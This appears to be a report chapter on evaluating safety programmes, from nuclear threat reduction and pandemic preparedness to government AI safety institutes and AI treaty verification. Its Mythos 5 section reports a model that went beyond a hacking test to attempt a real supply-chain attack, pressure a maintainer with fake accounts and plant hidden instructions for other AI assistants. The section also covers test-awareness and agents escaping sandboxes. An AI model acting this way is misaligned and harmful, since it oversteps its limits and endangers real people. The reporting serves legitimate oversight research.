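Changes in a funder's official language can also signal new priorities. CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, reported one such case in *NIAID staffers ordered to remove biodefense, pandemic preparedness language on website*. NIAID funds much of the government's early research on countermeasures. Removing the words does not cancel a grant, but applicants may infer that NIAID no longer wants that kind of work.

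## Measuring whether a programme reduced harm

A legislature that keeps a safety programme going for years will eventually ask whether it has made anyone safer. Officials can easily report inputs, such as money, equipment and training. Outputs are the direct results of the work, such as missiles destroyed or a better rate of catching smugglers. The legislature most wants to know the outcome, which is the change in the harm itself. A programme to stop nuclear smuggling could use all three measures.

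| Measure | Example | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Border guards trained | The money bought what officials intended | Whether the guards now work differently |
| Output | Share of planted test packages that guards find | Guards have become better at finding such packages | Whether real smugglers use another route |
| Outcome | Nuclear material that crosses the border | Whether smuggling has fallen | Whether the programme caused the fall |

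When a harm is rare, even a complete record of outcomes is weak evidence of whether a programme reduced it. Suppose there is a 2% chance of an attack each year without a programme, and an effective programme would halve it. The chance of 20 years without an attack is then 82% if the programme works and 67% if it does nothing. An evaluator who started at 50% confidence that the programme works should be only about 55% confident after 20 years without an attack. It would take about 227 years without an attack for that record to be ten times as likely under an effective programme as under a useless one. If at least one attack happened within the 20 years, the evaluator's confidence should fall from 50% to about 35%.

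Evaluators therefore rely on proxies, or they compare similar people or places with and without the programme.

### The 2012 review of threat reduction

Congress ordered the Pentagon to measure the effect of Cooperative Threat Reduction, and the Pentagon reported its proposed measures in September 2010. A National Academy of Sciences committee reviewed them and found the measures for eliminating weapons reasonable. It considered the measures for newer work, which trained and equipped other governments, only a starting point.

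At the Shchuch'ye plant in Russia, the Pentagon counted the nerve agent and munitions destroyed. The committee accepted this measure but wanted more detail. The process was meant to convert 99.99% of the agent into less dangerous substances, and the Pentagon had not said whether 90% would be enough. The nearby depot also held only about a seventh of the Russian chemical weapons still awaiting destruction, so success there would not show progress at other depots.

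The number of weapons destroyed is a fairly good measure of reduced harm because nobody can steal or fire a destroyed weapon. The main doubt is whether the owner would have destroyed it anyway, which the Nunn-Lugar scorecard could not show. The number of people trained does not measure whether training reduced danger, because that happens only if trainees learn something, stay in their jobs, change how they work and then encounter a thief or smuggler they would otherwise have missed.

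The Pentagon often could not check how its aid to Russia was used. According to the National Academy of Sciences, Americans taught Russian instructors how to train guards at nuclear weapon storage sites but had no access to the sites. They could count the secure railcars they supplied but could not see them in use.

The Pentagon measured its border security work by counting the miles of border it had helped to improve. This treated every mile as equal, although some stretches are nearly impassable, others have busy smuggling routes, and smugglers can move to the weakest point. In Ukraine, American officials and the border service had ranked the border by risk and started with the most dangerous stretch, so the work was better than the count indicated.

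Seizures are closer to the goal but harder to interpret, because a rise may mean guards are catching a larger share of smugglers or there are more smugglers to catch. Seizures of weapons material are also too rare for useful statistics, so border services use seizures of other contraband as a proxy. The committee thought Ukraine's interception of smuggled frozen chicken legs could count as progress if the Pentagon explained the connection.

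The biological programme had 49 measures, all weighted equally. One was whether a country's biosafety laws met American standards, although laboratories can be more or less careful than the law requires. With so many measures, a country could raise its average score without improving on the few that mattered most.

The Energy Department had similar trouble with its work on Russian nuclear material. Its main measure was the amount of material in secured buildings. A 1997 review advised it to count thefts and failed thefts too, according to the National Academy of Sciences. The department did not take the advice. Investigators had discovered 23 thefts in 1993 and 1994, and none from Russian atomic energy ministry facilities in the next two years. The programme may not have caused this fall, because thieves might have become better at avoiding discovery and the Russians were improving security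 themselves. Another review concluded that nobody could separate the American contribution from progress that would have happened without it.

For skills that people rarely use, the 2012 committee recommended exercises and surprise tests, ideally designed by outsiders. These test a border service in roughly the way that explosions of known size tested seismologists. An exercise can show whether guards would find smugglers, though not how often real smugglers will come. The committee rejected controlled trials because there were too few projects for a meaningful control group and conditions kept changing. That is a good reason not to run a trial on missile bases, but it doesn't apply to a programme that gives grants to thousands of people.

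### Grants for former Soviet scientists

Western governments paid Russian scientists to do civilian research to keep them from working for hostile states. In *Russian Scientists and Rogue States*, Ball and Gerber (2005) tested whether this worked by surveying 602 physicists, biologists and chemists in 2002 and 2003. About a fifth said they would consider working in a country such as North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq.

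The details come from the Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, an account of a lecture Ball gave in 2004. The scientists worked at 20 institutes. Half had received Western grants, 12% had applied without success and 38% had never applied. Among grant recipients, 12% would consider moving to one of the four countries, compared with 25% of the others. With about 300 people in each group, chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap. (The two figures average about 18.5%, not the 21% that Ball gave for the whole sample, and the account does not explain the difference.)

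Selection could explain part of the gap. Scientists who win Western grants may be more talented or better connected, and so have less reason to consider working in North Korea. Ball and Gerber partly addressed this by comparing them with scientists who had won only Russian grants, and found that the Russian-funded scientists were more willing to go. But scientists who already preferred to work with the West would be more likely to apply for Western grants.

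The survey also measured people's answers rather than their behaviour. The International Science and Technology Center programme funded the survey, which was evaluating the programme's own grants, so respondents may have wanted to please the funder. Russia's atomic energy ministry refused access to its institutes, which left many of the people Western governments worried about most out of the sample. Scientists in the sample who had done weapons research were no more or less willing to move than their colleagues. This is mildly reassuring about the omission, but scientists at the ministry's sites could still have differed.

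In *Saving Soviet Science*, Ganguli (2017) found a better comparison in a private charitable programme. In 1993 the financier George Soros began giving emergency grants to scientists across the former Soviet Union, eventually reaching more than 28,000. Each grant was $500, about a year's salary at the time. Soros wanted to pay quickly, so his foundation used a simple rule instead of peer review. Applicants needed at least three papers in qualifying journals since 1988 and had to meet limits on income and work abroad.

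The rule separated scientists who were otherwise much alike. Ganguli (2011), an earlier draft of the study, gives the example of two Moscow physicists who each published two papers in 1992 and one a few years before. The physicist whose earlier paper appeared in 1988 qualified, while the one whose earlier paper appeared in 1987 did not. A few months' difference in publication is weak evidence of a difference in talent or ambition, so a later difference between the groups probably comes from the grant.

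The draft estimates the effect roughly as follows.

1. Scientists just above the line were about 15 percentage points more likely to receive a grant than those just below it. The jump was small because many eligible scientists did not apply and the records were imperfect.
2. From 1994 to 1997, those just above the line published about 0.4 more papers each, on average.
3. If the grants caused the whole difference, each grant produced 0.4 ÷ 0.15 extra papers, which is between two and three.

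In a fuller statistical model, the estimated gain was 1.9 papers, compared with an average of 1.7 for scientists just below the line. A grant also raised the chance of still publishing between 1998 and 2002 by an estimated 40 percentage points, from about 50%. The extra papers cost the foundation roughly $100 each. As a check, Ganguli repeated the comparison for scientists who had just reached or just missed a fourth paper, which did not affect eligibility, and found no jump in publications.

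These estimates are uncertain. Dividing by 0.15 multiplies any error in the publication gap by nearly seven, and the results apply only to scientists close to the line. The estimates also come from a time when science funding had collapsed, so $500 would probably do much less in a country that already pays its scientists.

The grants had no clear effect on emigration overall, but they lowered it by an estimated 32 percentage points among Moscow scientists who kept publishing. Many emigrants went to the United States, Israel or Europe, so fewer departures did not necessarily mean less danger. Also, the recipients were basic scientists, not mainly weapons specialists.

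Ball and Gerber asked about the danger that concerned governments, but their comparison was weak. Ganguli's comparison was much stronger, but she looked at scientists' careers instead of that danger. The two studies make it likely that modest grants kept people in civilian science after their salaries collapsed, but they don't establish that any grant kept a weapon out of a hostile state's hands.

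### Preparedness scores and COVID-19

The Global Health Security Index scores countries on their capacity to prevent, detect and respond to infectious disease. Its first edition appeared in October 2019, just before COVID-19 tested that capacity.

Preparedness scores did poorly in early tests against COVID-19 deaths. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score for health* (2020) compared countries' scores on the Global Health Security index with their reported deaths per million people in the first months of the pandemic. The correlation was 0.31, on a scale from −1 to 1, so countries rated as better prepared tended, weakly, to report more deaths. The correlation for Joint External Evaluation scores was 0.37.

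Part of the problem was that well-prepared countries tend to record a larger share of their deaths. Suppose one country loses 1,000 people per million and records 90% of the deaths, while another loses 2,000 per million and records 25%. The official figures will be 900 and 500, so the first country will appear to have done much worse even though its death rate was half as high. Such errors were large enough to matter, because the true number of deaths worldwide was at least three times the reported number.

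Later research used excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in normal times. *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse* examined excess deaths in the first wave and argued that most of the uncounted deaths were probably direct results of infection. Of the index's components, the score for detecting disease was most consistently linked to these deaths. Age also matters, because COVID-19 killed mostly older people and richer countries tend to have older populations. When *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (2024) corrected for under-reporting and age, the association reversed, and countries with higher scores had lower death rates.

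The result also depended on when it was measured. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, tracked the larger European Union countries and the United Kingdom, and found that preparedness scores and deaths per person had a correlation of 0.52 early in the pandemic. The correlation had disappeared by the end of 2020 and was −0.55 by July 2021. An evaluator who stopped after six months would have concluded that preparedness was useless or even harmful.

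The corrected results give the index some support, but they do not prove that preparedness saved lives. Countries with high scores also tend to have more money and better hospitals, which would have helped them anyway. A correlation of −0.55 leaves about 70% of the variation in death rates unexplained. In July 2026, Jang, Choi and colleagues still described the differences between countries as incompletely explained (*Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*).

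### The expected value of preparing

Governments have to decide whether to fund a programme before they have evidence of this kind. They can estimate the harm it would prevent in an average year by multiplying the yearly chance of a disaster by the disaster's cost and by the share of that cost the programme would avert.

*Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics* (Glennerster, Snyder and Tan, 2023) analysed a plan to build enough factory capacity to vaccinate 70% of the world within six months of a new virus appearing. The plan would cost $60 billion at the start and $5 billion a year afterwards. Glennerster, Snyder and Tan estimated it would be worth over $500 billion more than waiting for a pandemic before investing.

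Their full model covers pandemics of every size, but a simpler version shows how the answer depends on the assumptions. They put the cost of COVID-19 at $13.8 trillion in lost output, $10 to $17 trillion in future earnings lost through disrupted schooling, and 7 to 13 million deaths. Valuing each life at $1.3 million, a world average, and taking the middle of each range, they get a total of about $40 trillion.

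They also use a discount rate of 4%, at which $1 a year for ever is worth $25 today. The plan therefore costs 60 + 25 × 5, or $185 billion in today's money. In billions of dollars,

net value = 25 × yearly chance × share averted × 40,000 − 185

| Yearly chance of a COVID-sized pandemic | 1% of harm averted | 5% averted | 10% averted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | −$175 billion | −$135 billion | −$85 billion |
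| 0.5% | −$135 billion | +$65 billion | +$315 billion |
| 1% | −$85 billion | +$315 billion | +$815 billion |
| 2% | +$15 billion | +$815 billion | +$1,815 billion |

If the yearly chance of harm is 1%, the plan breaks even by averting just under 2% of that harm. But errors in the assumed chance and the assumed share averted multiply. Halving both, from 1% to 0.5% and from 5% to 2.5%, turns a gain of $315 billion into a loss of $60 billion.

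Glennerster and colleagues based the 1% figure on a historical record of 476 epidemics since 1600, of which 271 had usable data on deaths and duration. An epidemic occurred in 7 of the last 20 years of the record, so the 1% estimate implies that each epidemic had slightly less than a 3% chance of being at least as severe as COVID-19. This assumes that the mix of small and large epidemics has stayed the same for four centuries.

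The estimate of total losses is less certain, because rare, enormous pandemics contribute so much to it. Glennerster and colleagues cautiously assumed that no pandemic would be deadlier than the highest credible estimate for the 1918 flu. They calculated an expected loss from all pandemics of $712 billion a year, but other plausible assumptions gave anything from $350 billion to more than $2.1 trillion. Nuclear terrorism has no comparable historical record, so estimates of its risk would have to rely much more on judgement.

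The share of harm averted is also an assumption, derived here from a model of how quickly factories could supply vaccine. The calculation can therefore justify starting a programme but can't show that the programme worked. Evidence from the programme can improve the estimate. For example, if a drill shows that the factories would need nine months instead of six, planners should reduce the share they expect to avert and repeat the calculation.

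### What to record from the first day

Later evaluators can't reconstruct most of the evidence they need. The academy's earlier reviewers warned that once a project has finished, it is too late to look for reliable signs that it reduced risk. Ganguli had to rebuild the publication records from a database because Soros's foundation had destroyed the original applications. The scores used to award a second grant, for research teams, were also gone, so Ganguli couldn't make the same kind of comparison for that grant. A new programme should keep at least the following.

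1. A short statement of the harm, how the work should reduce it, and the managers' initial estimates of the yearly risk and the share they expect to avert. They should date it and keep the original when they revise it.
2. The situation before work begins, such as how many thefts inspectors find or how long a laboratory takes to identify a disease.
3. What the recipient would probably do without help, including its existing plans, budget and timetable.
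4. The rule for choosing recipients, and the scores of everyone who applied, including those who failed. If there are more good applicants than grants, choosing by lottery among those near the line makes a fair comparison possible later.
5. A few important output measures, each with a minimum acceptable level and a target. For research, these should include who used a finding and what they changed, since the citation counts for the genome ethics centres could not show this.
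6. The results of exercises at the start, in the middle and at the end, including the failures. Someone other than the people under test should design them.
7. Incidents and near misses, together with how hard anyone looked for them. Ten seizures in 1,000 searches mean something different from ten in 100,000.
8. Outside changes that might also affect the harm, such as another country's aid, a new law or a fall in the number of people attempting an attack.
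9. An agreement that gives independent evaluators access to the sites and records, with money set aside to pay them and to preserve the files after the programme closes.

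## Government AI safety programmes at the end of 2026

Most government programmes on AI safety are too young to have the long records that evaluators want. Britain set up its AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2023. In *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) count similar bodies in ten other countries. These institutes study products that private companies own, so they have an access problem like the Nunn-Lugar programme's. Some of their research also relies on industry money, much as genome ethics scholars relied on money from the genome project.

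### Britain's AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside the British government. By its own figures, it has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing. Its staff test frontier models, often before release, for risks to national security and public safety. They also study alignment and the safeguards that stop a model from helping with dangerous requests.

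Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that these tests have found dozens of vulnerabilities, and that safety non-profits around the world use AISI's evaluation tools. When AISI finds a vulnerability in an unreleased model, the developer can fix it before release. But the number of vulnerabilities found doesn't measure how much safer the released models are.

In July 2026 AISI warned that lower-budget tests can make a model look less dangerous than it is, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). A model may fail to break into a system with a little compute but succeed with more, so good tests are expensive. A finding that a model "cannot" do something means little unless the testers say how much compute they gave it.

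AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. It relies on developers' goodwill, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri think this arrangement has been under threat. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a committee of MPs, reached a similar view in November 2026. Its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee early access to models, disclosure of incidents, or action when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. The committee listed ten gaps in British law, including the lack of any power to demand a model, require incident reports or halt a release.

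The government had already begun to seek some of these powers. On 12 October it announced changes to legislation and new arrangements for responding to incidents (Muncaster, 2026, *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*). That month it also proposed a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that the clause would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their systems, wherever the companies are. The clause may be hard to enforce, because most of the leading developers are based in the United States or China. A company that objected might also give AISI only what the law required, and much of the institute's best work has needed more.

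Ministers use AISI's advice. In the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), published at the end of November, AISI's two directors warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems. On 30 November, Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, and called for an international agreement at the G20 in 2027 (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

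### Investigating an attack by Mythos 5

One of AISI's most detailed studies followed an accident in its own testing. In July 2026 it gave several models, including Mythos 5 from the American company Anthropic, a "capture the flag" exercise, in which a model must retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network. The testers had left internet access on, as they normally did at the time, and Anthropic's safeguards against hacking were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations.

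In the worst run, the model attempted a supply-chain attack (planting malicious code in software that other people rely on). It submitted a harmful change to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. It also tried to trick other AI coding assistants with hidden instructions. AISI says no harm resulted.

Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as a "persona" invented for the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined whether this was an honest mistake.

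1. They took the record of the run up to the moment before the model submitted the malicious code, and had it condensed into a summary. Models on long tasks routinely work from such summaries, because they can only take in a limited amount of text at once.
2. They added up to 16 pieces of information to the summary, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise.
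3. They let Mythos 5 carry on from the altered summary for up to 50 turns. A simulator with no internet access supplied the responses, so nobody was at risk.
4. Separately, they gave the model the same summary and asked it whether an attack would harm a real person and whether the exercise allowed it.

With about four additions, Mythos 5 began to answer more than half the time that an attack would be harmful and against the rules. But it still attacked in every run, even with all 16 additions. The researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and the model attacked in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be from about 3% to 31%. A developer would also normally put such an order in the main instructions, to which a model may give more weight than to its own notes.

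Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that the model probably engaged in "motivated reasoning", favouring whatever conclusion would let it finish the task. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though human programmers who use such assistants keep the same kind of file. The researchers listed 15 types of clearly invalid argument for the idea that the maintainer was simulated, and Mythos 5 used them more often than any other model they compared.

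That last fact is weaker evidence than it looks. The maintainer really was human, so arguments for that answer had a good chance of being valid, and bad arguments would tend to support the false one. The difference between what the model said when questioned and what it did is stronger evidence, because it does not depend on anyone judging the model's arguments. The researchers suspect the cause was that training rewarded the model for completing tasks, but they did not have enough information about Anthropic's training to test this.

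They also built 100 new simulated exercises to find out how common the behaviour was. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the exercise.

| Model | Developer | Runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
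| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |

A low figure does not always mean that a model was well behaved. When GPT-5.5 gave up on an attack, the main reason in its written reasoning was a practical obstacle, such as being unable to open an account, so it might have gone further in an easier setting. Anthropic's models after Mythos 5 mostly stopped because they judged an attack harmful or out of bounds, but they also suspected that their alignment was being tested much more often than Mythos 5, which raised that possibility in only 2% of its runs. The newer models may be safer or better at recognising a test, and this experiment cannot distinguish between the two. GPT-6 Astra's result is also doubtful, because in 89% of its runs it stated that the responses it was getting were fabricated, and it might act differently on the real internet.

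The study depended on unusually good access. AISI could read the models' full reasoning and run them with their hacking safeguards off. A few researchers at AISI and Anthropic could see the complete records of the incident. AISI is sharing those records with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, for a separate review. A law probably could not have compelled this much cooperation, but it could have guaranteed AISI access to the models.

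AISI has since stopped routinely leaving internet access on and has strengthened the isolation and monitoring of its tests. Järviniemi and colleagues advise other testers to take bad behaviour seriously even when a model's output describes its surroundings as simulated, because Mythos 5's output described a real person that way.

### The October 2026 package

On 24 October the British government announced about £600 million for AI, most of it for security. The items listed in Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) add up to £621 million, and EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) puts the security part at £415 million. Only £120 million of that, or 19% of the whole package, goes to AISI to research and test AI models.

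The rest of the security money pays for defence against biological and computer attacks. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) sets out £100 million for an AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect and track biological threats, and £65 million for disease surveillance and medical countermeasures. Another £60 million will pay for a National Cyber Shield built around AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. A new centre that uses AI to find weaknesses in the country's infrastructure and economy will receive £70 million.

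These are safety programmes too, and they may protect people from attackers who use AI. But they would have some value even if AI developers had solved alignment, because diseases and hackers would still exist. Progress in them is also weak evidence of whether a frontier model will follow its instructions. Counting all £415 million as "AI safety" would make Britain's research on the models themselves look more than three times as large as it is.

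HM Treasury did not say how many years the £120 million total covers, so its effect on AISI's annual budget is unclear. If the government spends it evenly over four years, the budget would rise by about 45%. Spending it all in one year would nearly triple the budget, which would then fall back.

OpenAI and Anthropic will also give the biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The maximum is twice the laboratory's public funding, but credits cost the companies less than their face value, and the laboratory can spend them only on the issuing company's products.

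### Grants, donated computing and ARIA

AISI also funds research outside the institute. Its Alignment Project, announced in summer 2025, had a fund of £27 million by February 2026, when it awarded its first grants to 60 projects in eight countries. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of the fund, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. AISI says grants in 2025 ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. Researchers can also receive computing power, credits for commercial models and advice from AISI's alignment team. A separate Challenge Fund offers up to £200,000 per project for work on problems such as cyber-attacks and misuse.

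OpenAI provides about a fifth of the Alignment Project's money, so grantees have the same potential conflict of interest as the genome ethics scholars. The risk is smaller than if OpenAI ran the fund, because a government institute leads it and several other funders contribute. OpenAI also has a legitimate interest in the results, since it can use a better alignment method in its own models.

In October 2026 the chip company Nvidia promised British AI safety researchers $250 million worth of computing over five years. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026) reports that the researchers will receive computing capacity rather than money. The work involves Imperial College, the BOLD research programme led by Oxford University, and the SOFAIR research programme led by University College London. They will study the safety of AI agents, the security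 of open models, and defences that work in real settings. Nvidia planned to supply the computing through British cloud companies but had not yet named them or settled the terms.

The gift is worth $50 million a year (about £37 million), which is more than half of AISI's regular budget. It could matter a good deal to academics, who often cannot afford experiments on large models. But it cannot pay salaries, so universities will need grants to hire the people who use it.

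Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research, has taken a more mathematical approach with its Safeguarded AI programme, launched in 2024 with £59 million. The original design had three parts: a mathematical model of the setting where an AI system will work, a precise statement of what must not happen there, and a checker to prove that the system will stay within those limits. The design suits settings such as an electricity grid, where engineers can write down what counts as a failure. It is much harder to apply to a general assistant such as Mythos 5, because nobody has a complete mathematical model of the internet or the people who use it.

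### The United States

The American counterpart to AISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the government's standards agency, NIST. It was called the AI Safety Institute until the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. Congress allowed it up to $10 million for the 2024 fiscal year, a small fraction of AISI's budget. CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements with developers.

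CAISI can examine Chinese models without an agreement when their developers publish them for anyone to download. In September 2025 it reported on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Agents built on the most secure DeepSeek model were, on average, 12 times as likely as leading American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in the material they were working on. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, also used the report to promote American AI. The measurement could still be correct, but outside scientists need to repeat a tester's work when its parent department has a commercial interest in the result.

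In September 2026 several companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

The accord provides for oversight but has no research budget. Its deadlines are easy to check, but a company can meet them by appointing a weak team and a friendly auditor. The auditors are also due a month before the standards, which makes the problem worse. VaxGen's vaccine contract had the same flaw.

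The US government is spending far more on using AI than on making it safe. The Genesis Mission, which the White House announced in November 2025, is a capability programme to speed up scientific research with AI. By July 2026 federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion to it for research awards, scientific datasets and facilities. The Energy Department leads the work, and officials chose 278 projects from over 5,000 applications, according to *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026).

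At least some of the $5 billion comes out of existing science budgets. Kovac (2026), in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*, reports that the National Science Foundation and NASA are among the agencies paying, while total federal research funding is due to fall in 2027. The administration has also proposed letting political appointees, rather than peer reviewers, choose which research to fund, and thousands of scientists object. Under that rule, federally funded AI safety researchers could lose the independence that peer review gave the genome ethics scholars.

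The Genesis Mission's $5 billion is about 30 times the extra money that Britain gave AISI in October.

### The European Union

The European Commission has the legal powers that AISI lacks. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has let the Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers. The Next Web reported in August that fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

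The Commission may soon make its first serious use of these powers. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that it planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, perhaps before the end of the month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the Act exempts research. If they are right, the Commission's powers cover a model once it is on sale but not the tests in which some of the worst known incidents happened.

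A regulator also needs people who can understand the information it has the right to see. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for about €9 million of outside technical help with assessing the risks of general-purpose models. That is much less than AISI spends, so for now Britain probably has the larger team of testers, although the EU has stronger powers.

### Canada, Japan, Singapore and China

Canada announced its AI safety institute in November 2024, with C$50 million over five years. CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, runs the institute's research programme for outside scientists. In February 2026 Amii, an AI institute in Alberta, announced that the programme would fund four Canadian researchers through Britain's Alignment Project (Amii, 2026). Through such an arrangement, a small country can contribute without building a complete programme of its own, and its researchers get support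 from Britain's AISI.

Japan set up its institute in February 2024 within a government agency for information technology. It has concentrated on guidance, such as how to evaluate a model or attack it to find its weaknesses. Singapore made an existing centre at Nanyang Technological University its institute; the government had funded the centre with S$50 million. The centre has worked on joint tests with other countries' institutes, including tests of whether models behave as safely in other languages as they do in English. None of the three institutes is a regulator.

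China has no single institute like AISI. In February 2025, universities, state-backed laboratories and other organisations formed the China AI Safety and Development Association to represent the country in international discussions. The government relies more on regulation. In November 2026 its economic planning agency said that China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for AI systems at every stage from development to use, according to the Chinese news site ifeng.

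### Public budgets beside private money

The next table converts British figures at the exchange rate Reuters used in October 2026, about $1.34 to the pound. The amounts cover different periods and are not all cash, so they give only a sense of scale.

| Money | $ million | Period |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's regular budget | 88 | One year |
| Extra funding for AISI | 161 | Not stated |
| Alignment Project fund | 36 | Total by February 2026 |
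| Private funding for Resolution | 160 | Total |
| Nvidia's computing for British researchers | 250 | Five years |
| Genesis Mission | over 5,000 | Total pledged |
| Anthropic's operating expenses | over 12,000 | One year |

AISI's regular budget is less than 1% of what Anthropic, one of the companies whose models it tests, spends in a year. Most of Anthropic's spending is not for safety, so this comparison does not establish that the company does more safety research than the government. The difference in scale affects AISI's recruitment, because it pays less than the private sector, and limits how much compute its testers can use.

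Private donors now fund AI safety on the same scale as governments. Resolution, a non-profit run by Geoffrey Irving, who has also been AISI's chief scientist, has $160 million. This is almost exactly what the British government added to AISI's funding in October. A non-profit can set its own salaries and change direction quickly, and it does not depend on a minister's support. But it can't require a company to do anything, and its donors can stop giving without explaining why to a parliament.

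### The programmes compared

The table lists the main programmes alongside five of the tasks that earlier safety programmes faced. The last column shows what each programme can count now, usually an output. Research on how to verify international limits on AI is a separate field.

| Programme | Target | Access | Funding | Use of findings | What it can measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI (Britain) | Find dangerous abilities and conduct in frontier models | Voluntary, sometimes very deep | £66 million a year, plus £120 million | Developers fix faults; ministers seek advice | Faults found; rates of bad conduct in tests |
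| Alignment Project (Britain and partners) | Methods that keep AI under human control | Computing and credits for commercial models | £27 million, partly from companies | Developers can choose to adopt a method | Projects funded and results published |
| Safeguarded AI (Britain) | Mathematical proof that a system stays within limits | Researchers build their own tools | £59 million at launch | Engineers in fields with clear definitions of failure | Whether a proof holds for a stated setting |
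| CAISI (United States) | Tests and standards for AI models | Voluntary, or models that anyone can download | Up to $10 million in 2024 | Government departments and developers | Differences between models in tests |
| White House accord (United States) | Safety teams, audits and internal controls | Auditors whom the companies hire | Companies pay | Company managers and the White House | Deadlines met |
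| AI Act (European Union) | Compliance by general-purpose models | Legal power to evaluate | EU budget; about €9 million for outside help | The Commission can restrict sales or impose fines | Breaches found and corrected |
| Canadian institute | Research on AI risks | Partly through the Alignment Project | C$50 million over five years | Researchers and government | Projects funded and results published |
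| Japanese institute | Guidance on evaluation | Voluntary | Government agency | Companies that test their own models | Adoption of the guidance |
| Singaporean institute | Test methods, including for several languages | Voluntary, with other institutes | S$50 million for its host centre | Other institutes and developers | Differences between languages in tests |

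## Developing ways to verify limits on AI

A treaty to limit AI might cap the size of training runs, or forbid companies to release a frontier model before it had passed certain tests. Neither side would want to comply unless it could tell whether the other was complying too, which is the same problem that scientists discussed in Geneva in 1958.

Three studies examine how inspectors could check such rules. Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart published one in November 2024 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which thinks powerful AI is likely to kill everyone if developers build it under current conditions. MIRI's *Summary* gives the main points. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) from the research institute RAND, is a longer treatment. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, from an Oxford University initiative,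 Harack, Trager and colleagues made deliberately pessimistic assumptions about how hard verification would be.

Other countries can detect an underground explosion from the shaking it causes, even without the cooperation of the government responsible. Computation is harder to detect because it leaves much less trace. Satellites can find a large data centre and its power supply, but Harack and colleagues conclude that a government cannot reliably learn the details of a rival's computing without the rival's help. Inspectors would therefore need access to data centres, whose owners would want to protect their models, data and military secrets.

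### What inspectors would have to find out

Inspectors would need to know where large numbers of AI chips are, what the chips are running, and what tests a model has passed. All three studies focus on chips because they are physical objects, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy. Baker and colleagues consider only work that uses thousands of chips for several months, which would exempt most smaller users. They divide the job roughly as follows.

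1. Confirm that the computing work an owner declares is what the owner says it is.
2. Confirm that the declared models have the required properties, such as a low enough score on a test of dangerous abilities.
3. Account for all the computing capacity of the known data centres.
4. Look for hidden data centres and large scattered collections of chips.

Nuclear inspectors once neglected the last of these tasks. Baker (2023) recounts in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that the system for stopping the spread of nuclear weapons originally concentrated on the sites governments declared, and repeatedly missed secret ones. After Iraq nearly developed a bomb despite inspections, governments greatly strengthened the system. The stronger version has had no known major failures, although few governments are known to have tried to evade it.

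### Counting the chips

Chip accounting could work like this.

1. Manufacturers record the serial number and buyer of every AI chip.
2. Owners declare where they keep their chips.
3. Inspectors visit, count the chips, look for tampering and install cameras.
4. The inspectors compare their count with the sales records and investigate any missing chips.

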